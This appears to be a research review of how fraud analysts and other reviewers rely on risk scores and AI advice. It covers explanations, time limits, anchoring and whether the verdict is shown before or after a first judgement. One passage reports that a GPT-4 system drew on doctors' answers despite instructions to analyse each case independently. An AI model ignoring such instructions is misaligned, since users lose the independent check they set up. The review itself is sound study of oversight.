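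The published mean time fell from 67.3 seconds with TreeSHAP to 56.3 with random explanations because the analysts escalated less often. Without the escalation penalty, the times are 48.1 and 49.1 seconds, so the analysts themselves were no quicker. TreeSHAP was the first explanation arm tested and the fake explanations came last, and Amarasinghe and colleagues suggest that the analysts got better at disregarding explanations. The times without the penalty weaken that suggestion.

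In interviews after the experiment, one analyst described giving up on explanations that made no sense, which sped up the work. Another read every explanation and checked it against the order. Amarasinghe and colleagues think analysts may not check explanations that carefully with live orders, so the experiment may overstate how much explanations slow people down.

The explanations may have led analysts to miss more fraud. The analysts caught 49% of frauds with the score alone, between 38% and 41% with the real explanations, and only 30% with the irrelevant ones. Each arm contained only about 75 frauds, so these percentages are rough estimates, and the paper reports no significant difference. But a list of harmless-looking features could plausibly reassure an analyst about a fraudulent order, and ruling that out would take a larger experiment.

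Martin and colleagues offer a reason why the real explanations did not help. They trained machine-learning models to stand in for the analysts, giving each model the information an analyst would see. Each model was trained on 1,000 transactions and tested on 500 others. Models that received an explanation did not do significantly better than a model that received only the order details and the score. The explanations apparently contained little usable information about fraud beyond what was already on the screen, so even an analyst who read them carefully had little to gain.

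### Why the two experiments disagree about accuracy

Amarasinghe and colleagues changed several things at once, and no later experiment has tested each change separately. Some arithmetic can still narrow down the explanation.

The most obvious possible explanation for the differences between experiments is the fraud rate. An analyst who approves most orders will appear inaccurate when half of them are fraudulent and accurate when 15% are. Applying each experiment's error rates to the same mix of orders can correct for this.

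| | Accuracy if 50% are fraud | Accuracy if 15% are fraud |
|---|---|---|
| 2021, order details only | 60% | 77% |
| 2021, details and score | 53% | 72% |
| 2022, order details only | 65% | 76% |
| 2022, details and score | 69% | 82% |

At a fraud rate of 15%, analysts in the two experiments do almost equally well when they see only the order details. The results conflict only when the analysts also see the score, and this conflict remains at either fraud rate.

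The artificial mix could still have changed how the analysts behaved. Amarasinghe and colleagues suggest that analysts who expected little fraud would do worse on a balanced sample. That would explain why they missed so many frauds in 2021, but they presumably had the same expectation with and without the score. A change in expectations should also move their decision threshold, so that they reject more of both kinds of order or fewer of both. With the score in 2021, they instead rejected fewer frauds and more honest orders. Their sensitivity (*d* in signal detection theory) fell from 0.64 to 0.18 that year and rose from 0.85 to 1.16 in 2022.

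If sensitivity grows with the square root of time, spending less time on each order would explain only part of the analysts' worse performance in 2021. A cut from 59.5 to 44.6 seconds would lower *d* from 0.64 to about 0.56, much less than the reported drop.

The other changes explain even less of the conflict. Switching to PDR cannot account for it, because the experiments' results conflict on plain accuracy. The option to escalate probably helped the analysts most when they could not see the score, since they escalated more often then and Amarasinghe and colleagues counted every escalated order as correctly decided. That would hide some of the score's benefit in 2022 rather than create it.

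The stages came in the same order in both experiments, so order alone cannot explain the opposite results, but it makes each result harder to interpret. The analysts always saw the score after working through a batch without it, so any effect of practice or fatigue would look like an effect of the score. Approval rates in 2022 show signs of such a drift, rising from 72% of orders in the first stage to 81% in the second, 82% to 85% with the real explanations and about 86% with the fake ones at the end. The analysts had also gained experience from the 2021 experiment.

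Chance may explain much of the difference between the 2021 and 2022 results. The standard error of each change in *d* is roughly 0.2 to 0.3, so neither the fall in 2021 nor the rise in 2022 is clearly different from zero. The claim that scores make fraud analysts less accurate is based on about 400 decisions by three people. The 2022 result deserves more weight because the sample was larger and the conditions were closer to real work. It supports the view that a score helps experienced analysts work through a queue without catching fewer frauds.

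One analyst found even the 2022 experiment much less stressful than live review, because there were far fewer transactions for the time available. The analysts also said that managers regularly tell them what to prioritise, and that the speed expected of them changes at busy times such as Black Friday. They normally receive periodic feedback on their mistakes, but they received none in the experiment. These differences make it risky to apply the results to analysts working against a deadline.

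### How closely the analysts followed the score

The reanalysis by Martin and colleagues comes closest to measuring reliance. They checked how well the model's score predicted the analysts' verdicts in the three arms with real explanations. When they compared an order that an analyst called fraudulent with one that an analyst did not, the first had the higher score 70% to 73% of the time. A figure of 50% would mean no relationship, and 100% would mean that the analysts had in effect applied a cut-off to the score.

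The analysts were therefore not just copying the model. But the figure of about 70% does not show how much the score influenced them, because an analyst and a model can independently flag an order for the same reason, such as a suspicious address. The same calculation is missing for orders that the analysts judged without seeing the score. If it also came out near 70%, the score would have had little influence on which orders they rejected.

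Martin and colleagues also compared the analysts with the model working alone. On the orders that analysts judged with the score but no explanation, the model alone would have had a PDR of 13.3%, compared with 9.2% for the analysts. The analysts also did better in the three explanation arms, by 0.2 to 4.8 points. They probably added something to the model's judgement, but the data do not prove it, because the confidence intervals overlap in every arm and the analysts got full credit for every order they escalated.

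In the interviews, Martin and colleagues asked the analysts to rate how important each item on the screen was for different reasons to approve or reject an order. Some items stood out when the order was fraudulent, but the analysts considered all of them similarly important when it was legitimate. If one bad sign is enough to reject an order but approval requires checking every item and finding nothing wrong, a time limit would mostly cut short the checks that lead to approval. Hurried analysts might then reject or escalate legitimate orders because they had not finished checking them. No one has tested this on fraud analysts.

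### What people look up when the computer is unsure

Reviewers' reliance on the computer also shows in which information they choose to open. *Drilling into dashboards* (Morar, Baber and colleagues, 2019) studied a simulated card-fraud task in which the computer suggested a type of fraud and people decided whether the suggestion was right. Sometimes the relevant information was already on the screen, and sometimes people had to open more windows to find it. The researchers also varied the level of confidence the computer reported.

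People adapted their decisions to the computer's stated confidence. They also opened more windows than they needed to, though they spent their viewing time efficiently on relevant information. The extra searching is mildly encouraging, since someone who had left the decision to the computer would have no reason to look further. But the number of windows a person opens is a doubtful measure of care, because some of that searching was unnecessary.

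The abstract calls the people in the study only "participants", and they were probably not fraud analysts. The study came out of SPEEDD, a European research project on decision support for traffic control and card fraud. *The Design of User Interfaces for the SPEEDD Prototype*, a project report, describes relying on informal conversations with bank staff because access to fraud departments was so limited. *Coping with Unreliable Automation*, Morar's (2018) doctoral thesis on the traffic side of the project, used students in at least one experiment. It similarly found that people searched for information differently depending on how reliable the automation was, even when nobody told them how reliable it was.

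The dashboard result is therefore only tentative evidence about fraud desks. Professional analysts know where to look and may need fewer windows, but they also have other cases waiting, which gives them a reason to stop looking.

### Investigators outside online retail

More recent studies include other kinds of investigators, but most lack the comparison needed to isolate the effect of a score. *Detection, Attribution, Narration* (2026) describes a system for finding money mules, people whose accounts are used to move stolen money. A language model wrote a short explanation of why each alert was suspicious. Three full-time anti-money-laundering analysts used the system for a month.

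Monthly alerts rose from 211 under the previous rule-based system to 302, and the share that proved worthwhile rose from 61% to 89%. That works out to about 269 useful alerts a month instead of 129, and 33 useless ones instead of 82. The analysts said the written accounts reduced the mental effort of sorting alerts.

Much of the improvement may come from better detection, since the new system chose different alerts. During the month of use, no comparison group of analysts saw the same alerts without the written accounts. If the analysts' own conclusions determined which alerts counted as useful, a persuasive account could also have raised the yield by convincing them. Their favourable comments do not establish that the accounts improved their decisions, since confidence had little relation to performance among the retail analysts.

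Research on healthcare fraud is at an earlier stage. *From Prediction to Explainable Provider Behavior Profiles for Fraud, Waste, and Abuse* (2026) presents a tool that summarises how a doctor's or clinic's billing has changed, and proposes a blinded comparison with several analysts as the next step. The test would measure how long reviewers take to explain a case and whether they need to request more data. Together, these measures would be a better indication of review quality than total time alone.

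Outside fraud, *How Analysts Use AI in High-Stakes Crime Linkage* (2026) observed working crime analysts using a model that ranks offences by how likely they are to share an offender. Mouse tracking showed that the analysts often checked the model's top candidates against a table of the offenders' behaviour, the evidence they traditionally use. Later sessions were shorter, but this does not show that the analysts checked less, because they had become familiar with the tool and the first case was more complex. However, they were working on a few serious cases under observation, and a fraud analyst with hundreds of alerts has much less opportunity to check each one as thoroughly.

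## Experiments on time limits and anchoring

Neither experiment with fraud analysts limited review time. The experiments that did limit it used other tasks, such as predicting students' grades or reading tissue images, and most of the participants were online workers. Studies in this field measure at least three different effects. Time pressure may make people less accurate overall, more likely to agree with the machine, or more likely to agree with it when it is wrong. Researchers often summarise this work without separating these effects, saying that hurried people rely more on machines. *Offloading Score* (2026), for example, calls the evidence for this "robust" and cites seven studies together.

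These effects can occur separately. Suppose a reviewer handles 100 flags, of which 80 are correct and 20 are wrong.

| Reviewer | Wrong flags overridden (of 20) | Correct flags overridden (of 80) | Override rate | Right decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unhurried | 10 | 5 | 15% | 85 |
| Hurried and careless | 5 | 10 | 15% | 75 |
| Hurried and more trusting of correct flags | 10 | 0 | 10% | 90 |

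The careless reviewer agrees with the machine exactly as often as the unhurried one, but her catch rate, the share of wrong flags she overrides, is 25% instead of 50%. The trusting reviewer agrees more often and makes better decisions. Readers can't distinguish these cases if researchers report only the level of agreement.

### More time to reject wrong advice

Rastogi and colleagues ran the experiment that most directly supports giving reviewers more time. They paid 47 online workers to predict whether students would pass or fail a class, using a model's prediction and ten facts about each student. The workers first practised on 15 students and learned the right answer each time. The researchers told them the model was 85% accurate, which was true of the practice cases.

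The test covered 36 students. For eight of them, the researchers reversed a correct prediction, so that the facts on the screen suggested the opposite of the advice. Each worker completed four blocks in random order, one each at 10, 15, 20 and 25 seconds per student. They could not move on until the time was up.

On the eight reversed predictions, workers disagreed with the model 48% of the time at 10 seconds and 67% at 25 seconds. In the fitted trend, disagreement rose by about one percentage point per second (95% confidence interval 0.1 to 1.8), so 15 extra seconds could raise it by anywhere from 1.5 to 27 points. The rise is more consistent with a flag that biases the reviewer's initial judgment by a fixed amount than with one that keeps biasing her strongly throughout the review.

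This is evidence of the third effect, that people agree more with wrong advice under time pressure, but not that they agree more in general. On the other 28 students, workers disagreed with the model about 10% of the time whatever the time limit. The published accuracy figures imply that the model was wrong about seven of those students, so the workers caught at most 40% of its natural errors, and extra time did not visibly help. More time may help a reviewer only when the screen shows facts that she can recognise as contradicting the advice.

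Rastogi and colleagues attribute the result to anchoring, but no group in the experiment judged the same students at the same speeds without advice. The hurried workers may therefore have been unbiased and merely short of evidence. They also had good reason to trust the model, because they had heard that it was 85% accurate, though only 58% of the predictions they saw in the test were correct.

### Giving more time where the model is less confident

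If time helps people correct a model's errors, an employer with limited hours could give more time to the cases where errors are most likely. Rastogi and colleagues worked out a rule for doing this. They assumed that extra time never reduces accuracy when the model's confidence is low, and never improves it when the model's confidence is high, because people might use the extra time to second-guess correct advice. Under that assumption, the best plan gives confident predictions the shortest allowed time and divides the remaining time among the others.

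Their second experiment tested the rule on 479 online workers and 40 students, half with high-confidence predictions and half with low. The rule gave 10 seconds for high-confidence predictions and 25 for low-confidence ones, an average of 17.5. The workers also saw three useful facts that the model did not have, so that they had something to add.

| Group | Seconds per student | Accuracy, all students | Accuracy where the model was wrong and unsure |
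|---|---|---|---|
| No advice | 25 | 61.9% | 61.8% |
| Advice, equal time | 17.5 | 61.5% | 36.4% |
| Advice, random time | 10 or 25 | 61.1% | 36.2% |
| Advice, time by confidence | 10 or 25 | 61.0% | 37.5% |
| Advice, time by confidence, with a "low" or "high" confidence label | 10 or 25 | 61.9% | 43.8% |

The rule did not improve overall accuracy. The model alone was 60% accurate, and no group with advice did better than the people who worked without advice.

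The last column has the clearest evidence that the advice itself lowered accuracy. For these students, accuracy was 61.8% among people without advice and 37.5% among people under the confidence rule. Both groups had 25 seconds, so time pressure cannot explain the gap. It is less certain that the gap should be called anchoring, because the researchers had again told the workers that the model was 85% accurate.

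Extra time did little to close the gap. Workers under the unlabelled rule had 7.5 seconds more for each of these students than workers with equal time, and their accuracy was 1.1 points higher. If the trend from the first experiment had held, the gain would have been seven or eight points. Adding the label raised accuracy by a further 6.3 points, and workers who saw it agreed with the model significantly less often on these students than the other groups with advice did (p = 0.003). But no group saw the label without the time rule, so the label might have worked just as well by itself, and adding one would cost a fraud department much less than lengthening reviews.

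The shorter limit did not increase agreement either. On confident predictions, workers with 10 seconds under the unlabelled rule agreed with the model 84% of the time, compared with 88% for workers who had 17.5 seconds. Rastogi and colleagues suspect that these workers came to distrust the model because they were given more time only on its low-confidence predictions.

A fraud department would struggle to use the rule inside a review band, because the cut-offs have already removed the cases where the model is most confident. The rule is better suited to a queue with a wide range of scores. Even there, an honest person whom the model confidently flags gets the shortest review. In the experiment, people without advice were right about only 29.8% of the students on whom the model was confidently wrong, so longer reviews might not have corrected many of those errors. Benefit claims usually give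 reviewers more to find with extra time than the student cases did.

### Pathologists with a ten-second countdown

The best evidence from professionals comes from *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026). The 28 participants were 25 pathologists, two pathologists in training and one other laboratory worker, and more than half had over 15 years of experience. They estimated the percentage of tumour cells in tissue images. Each person judged 20 images without AI and then, at least two weeks later, judged the same images with an AI's estimate on the screen. The AI was a real model, very accurate on about half the images and far off on many of the others.

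Half the images in each round had a ten-second countdown. The image blurred after 7.5 seconds, but people could still answer after the countdown ended. Rosbach, Kießig and colleagues (2024) chose ten seconds because it was the average time of the fastest person in a pilot test, as they explain in *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right*, an earlier analysis of the same data.

To measure the AI's influence, Rosbach and colleagues fitted a regression, which finds the formula that best reproduces the final estimates:

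final estimate = constant + *a* × (reader's own first estimate) + *b* × (AI's estimate)

The weights *a* and *b* measure how much the final estimate tends to change when one input changes by a point and the other stays the same. A weight of 0.41 on the AI does not mean people accepted its answer 41% of the time.

| | Weight on own estimate | Weight on AI | Average error with AI | Right answers changed to wrong ones |
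|---|---|---|---|---|
| No countdown | 0.57 | 0.41 | 11.7 points | 19 of 280 |
| Countdown | 0.50 | 0.48 | 12.2 points | 19 of 280 |

If a reader first estimates 30% and then sees an AI estimate of 60%, the formula without its constant gives a final estimate of 41.7% with no countdown and 43.8% with one. The countdown therefore changes the final estimate by about two points when the reader's first estimate and the AI's are 30 points apart.

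Rosbach and colleagues did not test whether that shift was larger than chance would produce. They fitted separate models to the hurried and unhurried estimates and showed that each weight differed from zero. Testing the difference between the weights would require a single model in which the weight on the AI could vary with time pressure. In their other models of about this size, the weights on the AI have standard errors of 0.03 to 0.04. If the same is true here, the difference of 0.07 has a standard error of about 0.05, and chance could plausibly explain it.

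A second measure of reliance was the distance a reader moved from her first estimate, divided by that distance plus the distance still left to the AI's estimate. It rose from 0.48 to 0.54 under the countdown (p = 0.017), which is evidence of more agreement with the AI, but the measure ignores the direction of movement. A reader who starts at 30%, sees the AI say 60% and drops to 15% scores 0.25, although she moved away from the advice. Hurried estimates are probably more erratic, which could raise the score without any extra trust in the AI.

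Another problem is that readers seem to have seen each image under the same time condition in both rounds, so the first-round "own estimate" for a hurried image was also made in a hurry. Without the AI, the countdown raised the average error from 13.6 to 15.3 points. A rougher first estimate predicts the same reader's answer two weeks later less well, and it would get less weight in the regression for that reason alone.

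The evidence for the other two effects is weaker still. When readers had the AI's help, the countdown raised their average error by only half a point, which was not significant. To count harmful changes of mind, Rosbach and colleagues checked whether each estimate fell on the correct side of 25%, the level of tumour cells that one kind of genetic test requires. Readers changed a right answer to a wrong one in line with the AI 19 times in 280, both with and without the countdown. The average error in those cases was 27.8 points with the countdown and 19.4 without it, and Rosbach and colleagues conclude that time pressure made the bias more severe. But with only 19 cases in each condition and errors that varied widely, the difference could easily be due to chance.

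The AI reduced readers' average error, but when readers crossed the 25% threshold to agree with it, they went from right to wrong 38 times and from wrong to right 29 times. Fraud review also ends in a yes-or-no decision, so a score that improves analysts' estimates of risk might not improve their decisions.

In *To Recommend or Not to Recommend*, Mastrianni, Kim and colleagues (2025) gave 35 emergency-care professionals a limited time to decide on treatment for simulated injured children. They decided correctly more often with an AI's information and recommendations than with no AI support, although some recommendations were wrong. The experiment shows that advice can help professionals working under a time limit, but it does not isolate the effect of the limit because every participant had one.

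### When hurried people follow the machine less

In some experiments, time pressure made people less likely to agree with an AI. In *How Time Pressure in Different Phases of Decision-Making Influences Human-AI Collaboration*, Cao, Gomez and Huang (2023) had people answer spatial-reasoning and counting questions alone before seeing an AI's suggestion. They separately varied the time for the first answer and the time for considering the suggestion. People followed the AI more often when they had longer to consider its suggestion, while the effect of the time for the first answer depended on the task.

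Mastrianni and colleagues point out that anchoring could explain both this result and Rastogi's. In each experiment, hurried people may have stayed close to whatever came first, which was the model's prediction in one and their own answer in the other. This fits a finding by Ask and Granhag, as described by Rosbach and colleagues, that criminal investigators under time pressure relied more on what they already believed than on outside information. A fraud investigator who has formed a theory of a case might similarly ignore a low score.

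That explanation does not cover everything. *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (Haduong and Smith, 2024) used the task closest to fraud review. In the experiment, 302 online workers judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or deceptive, which people get right only about 55% of the time without help. Each worker answered, saw the AI's answer and could then change their own. The researchers chose the reviews so that the AI was wrong about half of them. In the time-pressure condition, workers earned a 50-cent bonus for a correct answer only if they gave it within 30 seconds.

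Haduong and Smith measured how often workers with a wrong first answer switched to correct advice, and how often workers with a right first answer kept it when the advice was wrong. Among workers who also saw an explanation written by a language model, both rates fell significantly under time pressure. These workers became worse at telling good advice from bad, like the careless reviewer in the example at the start of this section. If they had simply stuck to their first answers, they would have resisted wrong advice more often. Overall accuracy fell slightly.

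The explanations may have contributed, because the language model could have produced a plausible reason for either verdict. Haduong and Smith also did not correct their p-values for the number of comparisons, so the result needs to be replicated. *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (2023), which also showed some people the advice after they had given a first answer, found only a marginal rise in overreliance under time pressure.

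The workers took about 30 seconds on average without a time limit, but only about 20 when a countdown appeared on the screen. A fraud manager who displays a generous time target could therefore shorten reviews more than she intended.

Rosbach and colleagues list other results that conflict with the usual summary. Rieger and Manzey found that people relied less on an automated aid when time was short. Zong and Guo found that time pressure did not significantly affect anchoring in consumers' price judgements.

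### How much of this applies to a fraud queue

The most important finding for fraud review, that hurried people accept more wrong advice, rests mainly on two experiments with online workers. The pathologists did not show this effect. They may have had too few cases with wrong advice, but their experience probably helped as well. In the same data, reliance on the AI fell by about 0.06 with each step up in experience, from under 5 years to 5–10, 10–15 and over 15. Only two of the pathologists had under 5 years' experience, so this is weak evidence about new recruits.

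The time limits of 10 to 30 seconds are close to retail practice, where the merchant's analysts spent roughly 40 to 60 seconds of their own time on an order. They are much too short to represent the review of a benefit claim or a laundering alert. With longer tasks, extra time may not lead to more independent thought. In *presenting at CHI*, Fu describes an essay-writing experiment with limits of 10 and 30 minutes. People who could use a language model from the start added very few arguments of their own when given 30 minutes.

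The participants also had all the evidence in front of them, and the researchers knew the right answer to every case. Wrong advice was far more common than in an accurate fraud queue. Seeing bad predictions every minute or two gave participants a reason to stay alert that analysts lack when their flags are nearly always right, so the experiments may understate how often hurried analysts miss a wrong flag.

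Participants in these experiments had little at stake beyond a small bonus. The evidence does not show that people check advice more carefully when mistakes matter more. *Raising the Stakes* (2025) found that people took longer over high-stakes decisions but still tended to defer more to wrong advice, though that increase in deference was not statistically significant. When Haduong and Smith fined workers 80 cents for each error, those who saw no explanation or a written one also became somewhat less likely to resist wrong advice.

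Finally, these experiments set a time limit for each case. Rosbach and colleagues note that pathologists normally feel time pressure from the number of specimens waiting, and analysts with a full queue feel the same pressure. An analyst with a daily target can hurry through ten easy orders and use the time saved on a difficult one. Rastogi's workers could not move time between cases, because they had to wait for the time on each student to run out even if they had already decided.

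## Experiments on when the reviewer sees the machine's verdict

A fraud screen can show the risk score as soon as a case opens, hold it back until the analyst has recorded a first judgement, or never show it. The two experiments with fraud analysts compared a visible score with a hidden one, but neither tried showing the score after a first judgement. Researchers have tested that order on logic puzzles, medical cases and mock trials. It should reduce anchoring, because an analyst who has already weighed the evidence can't start from the machine's number. But she may stay too close to her first answer and ignore a score that is right.

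### Logic puzzles against the clock

In *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure*, Swaroop and colleagues asked online workers to choose medicines for imaginary sick aliens. Each alien had a list of symptoms and its own rules linking symptoms to medicines, so workers could find the answer by logic alone. The best medicine earned one point, and a weaker one that also worked earned half a point. An AI recommended the best medicine 60% of the time, the weaker one 20% and a wrong one 20%, and it always gave a short reason.

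In the main experiment, 316 participants each worked on puzzles for 20 minutes. Each received no advice, advice with the puzzle, advice after a first answer, or a random mix of the three. Some also saw two clocks, one counting down the session and the other counting down a recommended 60 seconds per puzzle, but they could keep working on a puzzle after its clock reached zero.

| | Time per puzzle | Average score | Bad advice accepted |
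|---|---|---|---|
| No clock, no advice | 86 s | 66% | – |
| No clock, advice first | 76 s | 77% | 41% |
| No clock, own answer first | 79 s | 79% | 36% |
| Clock, no advice | 44 s | 51% | – |
| Clock, advice first | 41 s | 74% | 59% |
| Clock, own answer first | 55 s | 76% | 44% |

With the clock running, people who saw the advice first were 14 seconds faster (p = 0.02) and accepted bad advice 15 percentage points more often (p = 0.04) than people who gave their own answer first. Without the clock, the differences were 3 seconds and 5 percentage points, and neither was statistically significant. Among people who saw the advice first, the clock raised acceptance of bad advice by 18 percentage points (p = 0.008).

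This suggests that a time limit does more harm when the score is on the screen from the start. However, the evidence for this is the 10-point difference between the 15-point gap and the 5-point gap. The published standard errors imply that this difference has a standard error of about 8.5 points, so chance could easily explain it. In an earlier experiment by Swaroop and colleagues, 159 people alternated between working with and without a time limit, and the gap was 14 points either way. They kept hurrying after the time limit was removed, which may be why it made no difference.

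Seeing the advice first did not significantly lower the average score. Half of the bad advice named a medicine that worked, so people who accepted it lost only half a point, and those who saw the advice first may also have accepted more good advice. At the speeds in the table, someone under time pressure would also finish more puzzles in 20 minutes by seeing the advice first (about 29) than by answering first (about 22).

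### A phishing queue with the verdicts hidden

*Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (Bono, 2025) reports a trial with 167 professional security analysts, whose work is much closer to fraud review. Bono works for Microsoft, and the trial tested Microsoft's AI agent for sorting emails that employees report as possible phishing (messages that trick people into giving away passwords or money). Each analyst reviewed 25 emails.

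| Group | Analysts | Order of the queue | Agent's verdicts and reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 52 | Random | None |
| Verdicts hidden | 59 | Suspected phishing first | Hidden |
| Verdicts shown | 56 | Suspected phishing first | Shown |

Analysts in the hidden group did not know that an AI had sorted their queue, so any improvement over the control group would come from the order of the emails. Any further improvement among analysts who saw the verdicts would come from the verdicts and reasons. With only two groups, Bono could not have separated the benefit of sorting from the influence of the verdict.

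The agent labeled five emails in each queue malicious and 20 safe. It had made no mistakes on the original emails, so Bono planted two mistakes in every queue: a safe email marked malicious and a malicious one marked safe, each with a plausible reason. The analysts who saw verdicts also learned how often each kind was right, 80% for "malicious" and 95% for "safe".

Bono reports that analysts with the agent found up to 6.5 times as many malicious emails per minute as analysts without it. He credits 83% of the gain to the sorting and 17% to the verdicts and reasons. These figures count only the analysts' work on emails the agent called malicious, as if the agent had closed all the others by itself. The product normally works this way. About 12% of the emails in the original sample were malicious. A perfect filter that removed the rest would make each email an analyst opened about 8.5 times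 as likely to be malicious, even if the analyst became no faster or more skilled. A bank that automatically approves low-scoring payments already has most of this benefit.

The headline 77% improvement in accuracy depends on the same filtering and on an agent that makes no mistakes. Bono also calculated results for an agent that misses one malicious email in five. In that case, analysts and agent together caught 70% of malicious emails, compared with 79% for the control group, though the difference was not significant.

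Analysts who saw the verdicts took 50.5 minutes on average to review the whole queue, and the control group took 56.9, a difference that was not statistically significant (p = 0.47). (The paper labels its times as seconds, but they add up only as minutes.) The verdicts changed how the analysts divided their time. Those who saw them spent 2.8 minutes on each malicious email, compared with 1.9 in the control group, and slightly less on each safe one.

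| Agent's verdict | Analysts who saw it and agreed | Control analysts who reached the same verdict | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Malicious", correct | 88% | 82% | 0.37 |
| "Malicious", wrong | 54% | 48% | 0.57 |
| "Safe", correct | 86% | 65% | 0.009 |
| "Safe", wrong | 46% | 17% | 0.001 |

Bono concludes that analysts did not accept the "malicious" verdicts without checking them, and the extra time they spent on malicious emails supports this. But each analyst saw only one false alarm, and with groups of this size, the verdict could have made analysts anywhere from 13 percentage points less likely to 25 points more likely to accept the false alarm. A wrong "safe" verdict had a much clearer effect, raising the share of analysts who missed the threat from 17% to 46%.

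Part of that rise may come from the order of the queue. The analysts who saw verdicts reached the planted threat during a long run of safe emails, while the control group could reach it at any point. The hidden group had the same order without the verdicts, so its error rates could settle this, but the paper does not report them.

Bono recommends letting the agent close the emails it calls safe, since analysts mostly agree with it. His results also support hiding the verdict, because analysts who never saw it caught 83% of the threats that the agent would have let through, but they raised many more false alarms. In a batch of 20 emails that the agent calls safe, with one real threat among them, hiding the verdict would catch about 0.3 more threats and cause about four more false alarms. The trial's scoring treated a caught threat as worth four correctly cleared emails, so trusting the agent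 was the better choice. It would also be the better choice under the online merchant's costs, where a missed fraud is 3.75 times as expensive as a false rejection.

### Forcing a first judgement

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three ways to make people think before they accept an AI's advice. People had to give their own answer first, click a button to see the advice, or wait 30 seconds for it. The 199 online workers looked at pictures of meals and chose which ingredient to replace to reduce carbohydrates. The AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time.

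When the AI was wrong, people who immediately saw its advice and explanation accepted the wrong ingredient 64% of the time, compared with 48% across the three forcing designs. People chose the right ingredient in 8% of these cases with immediate advice, 27% with forcing and 49% with no AI, so forcing recovered a little under half of the accuracy lost to bad advice. There were no significant differences among the three designs, so the results don't show that asking people to answer first works better than delaying the advice.

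Across all the meals, forcing made no significant difference to accuracy. Participants rated the forcing designs as more complex than immediate advice (2.95 versus 2.64 out of 5). People who liked or trusted a system more tended to do worse when its advice was wrong, which is another reason not to choose a screen based on analysts' preferences.

### What happens to the first judgement

An accurate first judgement does not always prevent a wrong final decision. In *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024) had 150 people in Spain read witness statements and rate each defendant's probability of guilt as low, medium or high. The AI was right in two cases and wrong in the third. In the third case, 66% of people who judged before seeing the AI's answer were right, compared with 37% of those who judged after seeing it.

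The people who judged first then saw the wrong advice and could confirm or change their answer. Only 43% gave the right answer after seeing it, not significantly more than the 34% among people who had seen the advice at the start. Just 10 of the 74 agreed with the AI outright. The published counts imply that 32 chose "medium", which was wrong whatever the statements suggested. A fraud analyst who feels torn between her own view and the score might similarly escalate the case.

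People who judged alone were less accurate when the AI was right. Only 35% of those who judged before seeing its answers got both such cases right, compared with 63% of those who had already seen them. In a second experiment with 260 people and nine cases, seeing wrong advice again moved people's judgements towards it.

In another experiment, professionals rarely changed their minds after seeing the AI's results. Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022), in *Who Goes First?*, studied 19 veterinary radiologists employed by the pet-care company Mars, which was considering using the AI. The radiologists checked each of 40 dog X-rays for 33 possible findings. Eleven saw the AI's results with the image, and eight saw them only after making a provisional diagnosis. The eight revised just 70 of their 10,560 judgements, equal to about 5% of the judgements on which they and the AI had disagreed.

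When the AI flagged a finding, radiologists who saw the flag immediately agreed with it 71% of the time, compared with 65% for those who made their own judgment first (p = 0.07). On findings that radiologists seldom dispute, those who saw the AI's verdict immediately were two points more accurate when it was right (96% against 94%) and four points less accurate when it was wrong (62% against 66%). If those small differences are real, judging first would improve overall accuracy only where the AI is wrong more than a third of the time, and across all findings it was wrong about 6% of the time.

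The radiologists who judged first also called the AI helpful less often, on 17% of images compared with 36% in the other group, though with so few people this difference could be due to chance (p = 0.11). Both groups averaged about 190 seconds per image, but the standard errors are large enough that the study could have missed a real difference of a minute.

Confidence may help explain why some people keep their first answer and others change it. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) examined 206 answers that 27 people gave before seeing an AI's prediction, all of which differed from that prediction. Each extra point of confidence on a five-point scale was associated with 42% lower odds of switching to the AI's answer, after adjusting for whether the person and the AI were right. The sample is small, but the result suggests that making a first judgement leaves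 confident analysts less likely to accept the AI's advice, whether it is right or wrong.

Doctors did make good use of advice that came after their own judgment in Everett, Bunning and colleagues' (2025) *From Tool to Teammate*. The trial gave 70 doctors difficult written cases and a version of GPT-4 set up to compare its diagnosis with theirs. Those who judged first scored 75% on their own and 82% after seeing the AI's analysis. Doctors who saw the analysis from the start scored 85%, not significantly better than 82% (p = 0.22), but they scored 8.9 points higher on the final diagnosis and next steps (p = 0.026).

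The trial also revealed a problem specific to language models. Doctors who judged first pasted their answers into the system along with the case. Everett and colleagues had told the AI to analyse the case independently before considering those answers, but it appeared from the transcripts to draw on them anyway. A fraud team that wants an independent second opinion from a language model should therefore get it before showing the model the analyst's verdict.

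### Whether analysts still ask for help

The timing of the score may also affect escalation. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), people declined to answer 35% of the time without AI advice and 1% with it. When money depended on the answer, the figures were 39% and 7%. The merchant's fraud analysts similarly escalated fewer orders when they could see the score.

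Radiologists who saw the AI's results from the start wanted a second opinion on 11% of the findings that they had spotted and the AI had not flagged, compared with 6% for those who judged first. Fogliato and colleagues think the first group may have taken the AI's results more seriously. An early score could therefore reduce escalations overall but increase them when the analyst and the machine disagree. Judging first could also have a drawback, because analysts who have already committed themselves might treat the score as a formality.

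### What a first judgement would cost a fraud team

The extra time from judging first varies widely between studies. It was 3 seconds per puzzle without a clock and 14 with one. The doctors who judged first took 688 seconds per case instead of 631, a 9% increase that was not significant. *Impact of Artificial Intelligence Assistance on Radiologist Performance*, which pools studies of lung scans, found that looking at the AI's marks after a first reading added about 78 seconds per case, while showing them alongside the scan saved about 11. Neither difference was significant.

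Of the tasks in these experiments, the puzzles are closest in length to retail fraud review. The merchant's analysts spent about 38 seconds working on each order when they could see the score, so 1,000 alerts would take 10.6 hours. The table shows how much time a first judgement might add.

| Extra time per 1,000 alerts | First judgement on every alert | First judgement on a 10% sample |
|---|---|---|
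| Analysts, at 3 seconds per judgement | 50 minutes | 5 minutes |
| Analysts, at 14 seconds per judgement | 3.9 hours | 23 minutes |
| Senior analysts, if escalations rise from 2.2% to 5.9% | 6.2 hours | 37 minutes |

The last row uses the merchant's escalation rates with and without the score, at ten minutes per escalation. It applies only if analysts escalate before seeing the score. A team could avoid much of that time by letting analysts reconsider once the score appears.

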